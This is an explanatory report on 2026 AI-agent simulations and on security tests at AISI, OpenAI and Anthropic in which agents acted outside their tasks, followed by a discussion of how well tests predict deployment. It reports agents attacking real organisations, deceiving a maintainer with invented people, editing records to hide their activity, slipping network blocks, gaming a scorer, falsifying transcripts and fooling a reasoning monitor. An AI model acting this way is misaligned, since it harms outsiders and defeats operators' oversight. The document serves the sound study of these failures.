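Emergence AI builds AI agents for businesses. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, used the study to argue for a separate layer of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to guarantee that a system can't take certain actions. Verdict quotes him as saying that "no amount of model-level guardrails" will keep AI agents predictable over time. The study didn't test his proposal. All five worlds had the same technical limits on the agents, so the results can't show whether stricter limits would have helped.

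The company released its prompts and logs, and most of the criticisms above rely on material it published. According to Avaz, Nitta has said that the results are not a direct forecast of the real world.

Some readers have been less careful. The public AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, logged the simulation as *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026). Its AI-generated summary says Gemini maintained order, although the Gemini agents committed more crimes than any other group. Ian Copeland, in *What can five chaotic virtual societies teach us about AI procurement risk?*, advises companies to consider a model's "disposition" before buying it, and to ask how it will behave among other vendors' agents. This is sensible, but a buyer would learn more from a trial with its own tools and suppliers than from crime rates in a simulated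 town.

Nobody outside Emergence AI appears to have published a repeat of the study. The company began a second season on 29 June 2026. Nitta told Journal du Net, in *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), that the new season adds unexpected events and models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. It keeps the same characters and roles, so it will show whether other models behave differently in this town, but not how much of the behaviour comes from the roles.

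### Other towns and small experiments

Emergence World follows earlier simulations that were shorter and used one developer's models at a time. In 2023 researchers at Stanford built Smallville, where agents with memories formed relationships over a few simulated days. A year later the company Altera put many agents into the video game Minecraft for its Project Sid. According to Emergence AI, these agents took up specialised jobs, managed shared resources and spread a religion in four hours. Both projects showed that agents can produce recognisable social behaviour, but neither could show how agents built on different companies' models would get along.

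Smaller experiments can isolate a cause more easily. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment with four small societies, in which researchers varied whether the agents were easy-going or overconfident and whether they worked by debate or reflection. It complements Emergence World, which kept the characters the same and changed the models.

Horiguchi and colleagues (2024), also described there, studied whether agents would develop norms by themselves and stick to them, using a game in which players can punish cheats and anyone who lets a cheat off. Researchers can run a short game like this hundreds of times, enough to measure how often a norm takes hold, whereas a town that runs for two weeks gives them one history at a time. But agents can't take actions the game doesn't offer, such as burning down a library, so researchers learn only about the choices they thought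 to include.

Another experiment suggests that a model's answers about norms are a poor guide to its conduct, which supports watching agents act instead of only asking them questions. CASA tests whether models respect cultural and social norms, and includes tasks on simulated websites. Models did much worse as agents on those websites than when they had no website to work in, and the agents violated norms in more than 40% of cases. CASA tests agents one at a time, so it can't show how they influence each other.

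### Closed and partly closed economies

While Emergence AI observed agents in a simulated town, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus on designing the rules under which large numbers of agents trade. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, they classify agent economies by whether they were designed or arose unplanned, and by how freely they exchange goods and money with the human economy. They expect that, by default, an unplanned agent economy will emerge with few barriers between it and the human one, so trouble among agents could spread to people. One of their suggestions is to auction scarce resources among agents that start with equal budgets.

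*Distributional AGI Safety* extends the idea to AI as capable as humans, which it suggests may first appear as a network of narrower agents rather than a single system. It therefore proposes putting agents in closed or partly closed markets, with audits, reputations and human oversight. Neither paper reports an experiment, so whether such rules would work is still unknown.

Emergence World is a crude, partly closed economy of this kind. News and web pages came in, but the credits had no use outside the town. In the mixed world, agents gave each other 4.44 credits per agent per day, against 1.40 in the Gemini world and 0.81 in the Claude world. The mixed economy also looked the most unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.59. This measure is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. But only three agents were left in the mixed world,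 and the usual formula can't give more than 0.67 for a group of three, so 0.59 would mean that one survivor held roughly 90% of the credits. Results this sensitive to a single agent are weak evidence of how a market of thousands would work.

The town's records are more useful to anyone designing such a market. In the Grok world, agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. When the company compared the conversations with the payments and votes, it confirmed only two completed vote trades across all five worlds, and no completed bribes. An auditor who read only the messages would have reported widespread corruption, while one who saw only the payments would have missed the attempts. The audits that Tomašev and colleagues propose would therefore need to compare messages with payments.

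### The trade-off between scale and fidelity

It is hard to meet all of the Cooperative AI Foundation's requirements for a simulation at once. Emergence World had only ten agents per town, and even so the company avoided the leading models to save money. Live news made the runs harder to repeat, although the company can switch it off. Exact repeats will become impossible when developers retire the models.

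Simulating more agents would be much more expensive. The agent Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude world. At that rate, a town of 1,200 agents would take about 2.2 million actions, and the model would have to process an agent's memories and surroundings before each one.

The foundation suggests cutting the cost by training small models to imitate large ones, but the imitation would have to be extremely good. Suppose a small model makes the same choice as the large one 99.9% of the time. Over 1,826 actions, it has only about a 16% chance of matching the large model every time, and a town of ten such agents would make about 18 choices that the large model would not have made. Most of these would be harmless, but a single arson could start a feud and change what happens in the town afterward.

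To check whether a small model behaves like a large one, researchers would therefore have to run several towns with each model and compare how many agents survive, how many crimes they commit and how they vote. Matching results in towns of ten agents would make the small models more credible in a town of 1,200, but wouldn't guarantee that they behave as the large ones would there.

The foundation also invites researchers to use data from real deployments to design simulations and check them. A company with thousands of customer-service agents could count how often they make false claims to each other, then see whether a simulation of the same agents predicts that rate. Emergence AI made no such comparison, so its readers have to guess how well its results apply to real deployments.

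### What two weeks can add

The best argument for long runs comes from the Claude world. The company's classifier flagged nothing there until the tenth day, when the first suspected lies appeared. By the end there were 29 flags, of which 18 were confirmed lies and 11 were part of deception experiments that the agents had openly declared. A one-week test would probably have made the agents look honest, and it would also have missed Kade's outburst, which came on the tenth day.

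This weakens the company's claim that the fate of each world was essentially settled within a week. That may be true of crime and survival, but honesty in the Claude world took longer to change. The company's blog post makes nearly the opposite claim, that agent societies suddenly become dysfunctional, perhaps too fast for people to step in. Copeland repeats this warning to technology buyers. But crime in the Gemini world rose fairly steadily for the whole run, so anyone watching would have had plenty of time to intervene.

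If the agents began to lie because credits ran short, rather than because the simulation was long, a test that started them with few credits might have found the same behaviour in an hour. The long simulation would still have helped find this situation, which evaluators could then recreate in a short, fixed test.

These simulations are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The agents could write new tools and add them to the town, but across all five worlds they added only two and used them nine times in total. The simulations therefore provide almost no evidence of what agents do when they can greatly extend their own abilities. The crimes were also simple ones that the designers had supplied. A system much more capable than its designers might cause harm in ways that they built no tool for and that the crime statistics would not count.

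The study also didn't compare weaker and stronger versions of the same model. Its four models come from four companies that train them differently, so the results can't show whether agents become safer or more dangerous as they become more capable. Researchers could look for a trend by running the same town with several generations of one company's models. They would still have to extrapolate from models they can outthink in important respects to a superintelligence, which by definition they could not outthink.

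## What happened when AI agents were tested in 2026 and acted outside their task?

In the summer of 2026, it emerged that AI agents taking security tests had attacked real people and companies. AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic ran the tests, all of which asked agents to break into computer systems set up for the purpose. Some agents went well beyond those systems. People disagree about whether testing worked or failed here, and much of the disagreement is about how each test was set up.

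### AISI's 122 runs

AISI was comparing two simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, one established and one new. In each run, an agent had to find a protected piece of data in the network. AISI did 122 runs with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, all between 25 and 28 July.

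AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking requests, to measure the most the models could do. Both choices were common practice. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but not from the internet. No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines.

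Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models stayed within bounds in all 44 of theirs. If the runs were independent, a gap as large as that between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine runs may therefore have gone wrong because an earlier one had. The figures still suggest that Mythos 5 was the most prone of the seven models to going out of bounds, but the 21% rate may not hold in another test.

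In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. The agent combined programming with persuasion, which a test of either skill alone would miss.

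AISI noticed the unsanctioned activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. Nobody had been watching the evaluation, and by then the activity had been going on for up to three days.

AISI first attributes the behaviour to the agents' persistence, since the task was hard and they kept looking for ways to complete it. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the task harder still by leading the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the intended limits. The prompt can't be the whole cause, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also blames itself for being too slow to revisit its judgement, made for earlier models, that open internet access was an acceptable risk.

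AISI also hadn't specifically told the agents to leave the open internet alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. OpenAI, however, said that both of its agent's actions amounted to going online in ways the prompt prohibited, according to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, which cites Reuters. The two accounts may refer to different parts of the instructions. It matters whether an agent lacked a rule or ignored one, because better prompts would help only with the first problem.

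AISI adds that it saw a few events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In August it could not tell when the agent understood that its actions were real.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Unlike AISI, OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet. It had also meant to prevent them from contacting each other, but the agents got past both limits.

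OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says that between 11 and 13 July, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

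Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done as specified because of a flaw in the benchmark, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

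OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were messaging each other. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI shut down that installation, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side and four days before it linked that activity to the break-in.

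The outside investigation was thorough for the six days it spent on OpenAI's premises. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under test had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. A sandbox is supposed to preserve evidence, but these agents could alter some of it. The investigators' remit did not cover OpenAI's response to the early warnings, so the account of the missed alerts comes from the company itself.

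### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

Anthropic first disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July, after the Hugging Face attack had become public. It had found three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which Claude, its family of models, might have had internet access. The search missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe.

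The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In every case the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all the tests, so its mistake could recur across several models.

The models behaved differently once online. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into third-party systems but stopped after identifying them as real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after being unable to abort its task.

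| | AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Allowed on purpose | Blocked, but agents got past the block | Left open by mistake |
| Scale | 10 of 122 runs | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | 7 runs in 4 incidents |
| Most serious outcome | A failed attempt to plant malicious code | A break-in at Hugging Face | Break-ins at outside organisations |
| How the tester noticed | Security alert, within three days | Security alert, after the victim had disclosed the attack | Search of old transcripts, up to seven months later |

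The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among the other developers that disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents in the same period.

### Did Mythos 5 know that its targets were real?

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the company assumed the model believed this. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

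Its researchers had restarted the model from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence, without the preceding context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. This suggests the model could interpret the evidence reasonably well outside the task.

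AISI ran similar experiments on its own incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the original evaluation as a simulation. They gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The model frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express reports that the attack rate did not fall even when AISI edited the summary to explain that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

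According to The Indian Express, Mythos 5 never wrongly concluded that a simulated person was real, a mistake that a merely confused model should sometimes make. Its bad arguments all led to the conclusion that the target was simulated, which allowed it to carry on. AISI calls this motivated reasoning. The term need only mean that the model's intended action shaped its stated reasons more than those reasons shaped the action, not that the model deceived itself as a human might.

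Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day in October as AISI's analysis. Kumari reports the assessment's main figure in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, while three other models did so in 0–13% of replays from the same point. But 83% is the chance of an attack once a run has reached that point. In 34 of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model took no unsanctioned action.

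Motivated reasoning also makes agents harder to monitor. Anthropic found that a new monitor it tested, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the malicious package because the monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. The company's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude from this that evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model, even when the model's reasoning mentions that it is probably in a simulation.

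### What AISI changed

In August AISI promised to require a justification for internet access in each evaluation, to limit the connections agents can make, and to monitor evaluations as they run, with the ability to block actions outside the permitted scope. It also promised to check that tasks can be solved by the intended route. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had by then scanned around 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations.

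AISI published an update on its security changes and the work still to do on 1 October. Later that month AISI (2026) stated the principle behind the changes, which is that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests in July but no longer is.

AISI built Zero Energy, a cyber range modelled on a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way in, and ran every evaluation on it without internet access. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

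But AISI had again made a configuration error, which gave the models more access to the simulated network at the start than the researchers intended. The error put no outsider at risk because the internet was off. It weakened the result, though, because the models started closer to their goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits, including that no human defenders were responding to the attack. AISI plans to correct the starting position and to test from both outside and inside the network.

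AISI still makes mistakes, but it has become better at keeping them from hurting anyone. That is probably the most anyone can ask of people who build complicated networks, so a boundary shouldn't depend on every setting being right.

### The simulated follow-up

AISI also built a test based on the July incident. The agents again had a security task and access to what looked like the internet, including developers they could deceive and public code they could corrupt, but all of it was simulated. OpenAI's cyber filters were off during the test.

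Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports on AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI changed the instructions to restrict the task to a list of local systems, GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on simulated targets outside that list.

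It also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. This behaviour is hard to score because developers would want an agent to ask, and a human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. The number is unknown because nobody in AISI's test ever answered "no".

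In OpenAI's own evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. Both results could be correct, because OpenAI was summarising tests of many restrictions, while AISI recreated one kind of situation that was already known to cause trouble. AISI's headline figure also counts completed attacks, so a more skilled model would have a higher figure even if it attempted the same attacks equally often. Skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because AISI also found a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity in general for Astra.

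The follow-up's main weakness is that GPT-6 Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. Anthropic's replication has the same problem. In a task that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the lower rate. If awareness explains it, the newer models may be no safer outside a test.

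### Did testing work?

AISI presents its incident partly as a success, because the institute exists to uncover such behaviour before more capable models are widely deployed. Nobody had previously seen an agent deceive real people on its own initiative so clearly, and AISI found the behaviour, stopped it and published an account of it within about a week.

The timing reflects less well on testing in general. Kumari reports that a limited group of approved American organisations already had access to Mythos 5 by the end of June, about four weeks before AISI's tests. Anthropic's own checks before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe, and the company says it had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The January incident reflects even worse on testing, because it occurred in the kind of test that Anthropic regularly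 runs before release. Nobody noticed it in the transcript until August, after the company had moved on to newer models, so the evidence could not have delayed a release before then.

The GPT-6 Astra simulation is a much better example of testing working as intended. AISI measured a dangerous tendency before public release without harming anyone. But it could design the test because it already knew what to look for. AISI says it is an urgent, open question how to find failures that earlier models never showed.

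### Did the tests create the danger?

One could also argue that the testers caused the incidents. They told agents to hack, removed the filters, gave some of them impossible tasks and left them running for hours or days. Without AISI's test, no real developer would have received messages from invented people. AISI concedes that its test design enabled the behaviour to some degree, and Anthropic considers such misconduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

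The frequencies suggest that conditions matter a great deal. AISI saw unsanctioned action in about one run in 12, while Anthropic's first search found it in six of 141,000 runs, or about one in 23,500. The comparison is rough because many of the 141,000 runs probably had no internet access and most may have had tasks that the agent could solve. Still, AISI's rate would greatly overstate how often agents take unsanctioned action in everyday use.

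But the conditions can't explain why models behaved so differently under them. Mythos 5 went ahead in 83% of Anthropic's replays, while three other models rarely or never did. OpenAI's earlier records also show that the problem did not begin with hacking tests. On 8 May, during training, an agent working on a spreadsheet tried to break through a restriction to get linked files it couldn't reach. A few days later, another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing protein database it needed. Nobody had told either agent to attack anything. As in many of the later incidents, the agents could not complete their tasks by permitted means, which is a common situation in ordinary office work.

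Training may have encouraged the unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI says that the internal research model behind much of the Hugging Face attack was trained while agents could already reach a message board and the internet without authorisation. If that access ever helped an agent score well, training would have rewarded its use. OpenAI doesn't claim to have shown that this happened, but if it did, a poorly secured environment can change how a model behaves as well as let it escape.

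### Was it bad configuration?

The incidents look familiar to a security manager. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security consultancy IANS, emphasizes gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes the alert of 27 June. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is almost certainly true, and it is good news in a way, because people know how to disconnect a computer from the internet.

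It fits some of the three organisations better than others. Anthropic's tests had a plain configuration error. OpenAI had blocked the internet, but agents got round the block by exploiting previously unknown flaws, so OpenAI's failure was more that it carried on after the warnings. AISI allowed internet access deliberately, under a policy that had become out of date.

Critics say this explanation leaves out the model. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI for treating its problem as mostly mundane and publishing almost none of the agents' reasoning. The evidence supports the critics here. An open connection explains how an agent could reach a real company, but not why it attacked one. Anthropic's internal research model and Mythos 5 were both online by mistake, and only the research model stopped by itself. Its stopping was partly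 luck, since it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns.

The two explanations call for different fixes. Better isolation protects outsiders during tests, and AISI's later tests suggest that it works. But it doesn't help a customer who gives the same model real internet access because the job requires it.

### Were these the first steps of losing control?

In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared the events to the early steps of a loss of control. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators at OpenAI, gave her own view in Planned Obsolescence, calling the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

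Some of the resemblance is real. Hundreds of agents coordinated against their operators' wishes, divided up the work and researched how to alter the records of their own conduct. When OpenAI closed one channel, the agents found another within days. In AISI's test, other agents deceived people and tried to cover it up.

Anthropic's findings count against the comparison. In its four incidents, each agent worked alone, pursued no goal beyond the exercise and did not try to hide what it had done. AISI also concludes that its agents acted as they did to complete the task. Even in OpenAI's case, the aim was to get a passing score.

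This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the usual argument about superintelligence requires only a goal that is easier to reach with resources and freedom from interference, not a hatred of people or a secret plan. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and that goal led them to seek credentials, allies and control over the evidence. This is a small, real example of a mechanism that researchers had mostly argued for in theory.

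Nothing in the incidents suggests that people could not regain control. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI was much slower because it did not recognise what was happening, though the agents' activity on the message board had already fallen sharply by the end of 13 July, after many of their runs had ended. None of these reports describes an agent that kept itself running after its operators tried to switch it off. Researchers could study whether agents would resist shutdown by giving them a long task, a credible sign that shutdown was coming and a simulated means of preventing it.

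## How well does behaviour in a test predict behaviour outside it?

If an AI agent lies to someone in a test, evaluators learn that it can lie and sometimes will, but they learn much less if it doesn't lie. The agent might still lie in a situation they didn't try or in another run, or it might have behaved well because it recognised the test. More runs in more varied situations reduce the first two doubts, but do little to rule out that the agent behaved well because it knew it was being tested.

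### Lower and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that completes a task can do at least that much. If a model fails, a different prompt, further training or better tools might still let it succeed.

In a security test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. A later project, Naptime, kept the same model but changed the software around it. GPT-4 Turbo then exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times. Treating 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated its success rate by a factor of at least 14.

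Even when a model succeeds in a test, it can be hard to predict how well it will do real work. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard security test will probably score about the same on other questions from that test, but real tasks don't come from a standard set. Barnett and Thiergart mainly worry that a model will do better in the real world than in tests, because it can use approaches the evaluators never considered.

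How much a missed ability matters depends on who might use it. To assess misuse by people, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at drawing abilities out of a model, and they can have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training. They lose those advantages if someone steals or publishes the model. If the concern is an agent that pursues its own goals, evaluators have to match the agent itself, which may be able to use abilities that no person has found in it. It could also underperform on purpose. Developers can sometimes train a model to reveal a hidden skill, but they need examples of the right answers, so this doesn't work for skills that people lack.

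Honesty is harder to test than ability because it depends on what an agent chooses to do. Evaluators sometimes set up a honeypot, a situation in which the agent could do harm and apparently not be caught. An agent that does harm there has revealed a fault, but one that doesn't may either be well behaved or have realised it was being tested.

Barnett and Thiergart call these limits fundamental to any method that relies on observed behaviour. They are right if the aim is proof, but weaker evidence is often enough for evaluators. The 5% figure came from one way of running the model. If many teams with different methods and generous budgets had also failed, a hidden ability would have been less likely, though nobody could have said exactly how much less. Extra effort helps less when testing for honesty, because an agent that recognises one test designed to catch dishonesty may recognise all of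 them.

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that the science of evaluation was too immature to certify a system as safe, but still useful for checking developers' claims. AISI used quick automated tests mainly to decide where experts should look harder, and left open how often slower tests would confirm a reassuring quick result. It also noted that tests can overestimate a model's capabilities if evaluators search for the best prompt on the same tasks they later use to measure it.

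Evaluators cannot run a model that does not exist yet, so developers often predict what the next model will do by looking for precursors, milder abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous ability may appear at the same time as its precursor, or soon enough afterwards to arrive before the next scheduled test.

### The weakest link

Suppose a company wants to claim that its customer-service agent will not deceive people when deployed. Its evaluators run the agent 300 times in a simulated company, with language models playing the customers, and find no lies. Singh and colleagues offer a rule for deciding how much of the company's claim these runs support.

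Under the rule, evaluators list every kind of evidence the claim needs, meaning any whose failure would be enough to sink it. They grade each kind as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The claim then gets the lowest of the grades:

*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*)

Here *D* is the claim about deployment, *e*(*d*) is the grade for one kind of evidence, and the minimum covers everything *D* needs. The grades are a matter of judgement. For the customer-service agent they might look like this:

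| Evidence the claim needs | What the 300 runs provide | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable record | All messages, plus company records to check them against | Strong |
| A range of situations | Many complaints, some in which a lie would pay | Moderate |
| Hostile pressure | A few customers who push the agent to lie | Weak |
| Realistic people | Customers played by language models | Weak |
| Transfer to real use | No comparison with real customers | Absent |

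The company's claim is therefore unsupported, and another 3,000 runs of the same kind wouldn't help. A well-recorded trial with real customers might raise the last two grades to moderate. The claim's grade would then rise to weak, and the evaluators would have to work on hostile pressure next.

In WebArena and ToolSandbox, agents complete tasks with sandboxed tools. If someone uses a high score there to claim that an agent can safely use real accounts, Singh and colleagues grade the support for that claim as "absent", because the test provides no evidence that permission limits would hold on real accounts. The narrower claim that the agent can complete tasks with the tools it had in the test can still have strong support.

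This is a useful answer to Barnett and Thiergart's pessimism, since it lets evaluators keep a negative result by claiming less. It also helps them decide what to work on next. But the rule is crude, because an untested agent would get the same grade as the one with 300 clean runs, although a sensible buyer would prefer the second. Singh and colleagues say that the rule only limits what people may claim and gives no probability that a system is safe. Even strong grades throughout wouldn't prove the claim.

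The company could also change both its system and the claim by adding a separate check that compares every promised refund with the payment records before the message goes out. Most of the evidence would then have to concern the check, which is much simpler to test than the agent. Singh and colleagues suggest something similar for robots, but warn that a safety device is no longer independent if it relies on the same faulty sensors as the robot. A check that relied on the agent's own account of a refund would have this flaw, as did the Anthropic monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation.

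### How many clean runs are enough?

Part of the problem is that a test with too few runs can miss rare behaviour. If an agent lies in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no lie in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 runs without a lie, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the agent lies in less than about 1% of runs.

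The bound from a test with no observed lies may be too weak for a widely used product. With 1,000 such runs, the upper bound on the rate of lying is 0.3%, so an agent that handles a million conversations a day could still lie in 3,000 of them.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of containment. In October 2026 the AI search company Perplexity released the code of SPACE, its sandbox for agents. The company says the sandbox can keep agents contained, according to Albergotti's *Perplexity to give away its AI security software* (2026). Goodtech's *Agents IA en roue libre* reports 118 breakout attempts by leading models, all unsuccessful, and calls the sandbox "inviolable". An earlier report on a trial by Perplexity and Nvidia described 108 attempts by nine models, which also all failed.

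The difference between the two counts hardly matters, because the upper bound on the breakout rate is 2.7% for 108 attempts and 2.5% for 118. Either would allow about one breakout in 40 attempts, which is a good result for a sandbox but far from unbreakable.

The bound is much looser for any single model. If the nine models had 12 attempts each, the exact upper bound for one of them is about 22%. (The rule of three, which is less accurate for small numbers, gives 25%.) A model that could break out once in every ten attempts would have a 28% chance of failing all 12. The other models' failures are relevant, since the same containment stopped them all, but they are poor evidence about a model that is much better at hacking than the rest.

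Perplexity has an obvious interest in the result. Now that the code is public, outsiders can repeat the trial with more attempts and newer models.

### When runs are not independent

All these bounds assume that the runs are independent, an assumption that easily fails. For its *Decision Coverage Report* (2026), ConstantX tested NemoClaw, an Nvidia sandbox, on 19 scenarios, running each one six times. It found that the sandbox contained the agent in all 114 runs, and it reported a 95% confidence interval that allows a failure rate of up to 3.3%. That interval counts all 114 runs as independent, although most of them repeat an earlier scenario.

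If an agent always does the same thing in the same scenario, repeating the scenario adds no information, and ConstantX effectively has 19 observations. If repeats are only partly alike, the effective number is between 19 and the total number of runs. A standard correction estimates it by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats per scenario and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (identical).

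| Similarity of repeats (*ρ*) | Effective number of runs | 95% upper bound on failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 33 | 8.8% |
| 1 | 19 | 14.6% |

ConstantX could have estimated *ρ* if some runs had failed, by checking whether the failures clustered in a few scenarios. Because no runs failed, it can't estimate *ρ* from the data. New scenarios would therefore have been more useful than repeats.

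ConstantX recorded no signal from the sandbox's own protections during the runs. It credits the clean result to the model's refusals and to silent blocking by the operating system. The same sandbox might therefore do worse with a model that refuses less often.

Runs can also affect each other directly. In AISI's July test, agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs, and some later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

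### The wrong mix of situations

Even thousands of independent runs can mislead if real use contains a different mix of situations. Suppose the customer-service agent lies to 20% of customers who threaten to cancel and to no others. If 1% of the simulated customers make this threat, the agent lies in 0.2% of runs, and evaluators have a 55% chance of seeing no lies in 300 runs. If 10% of real customers make the threat, the agent will lie to 2% of all real customers, twice the upper bound the evaluators calculated.

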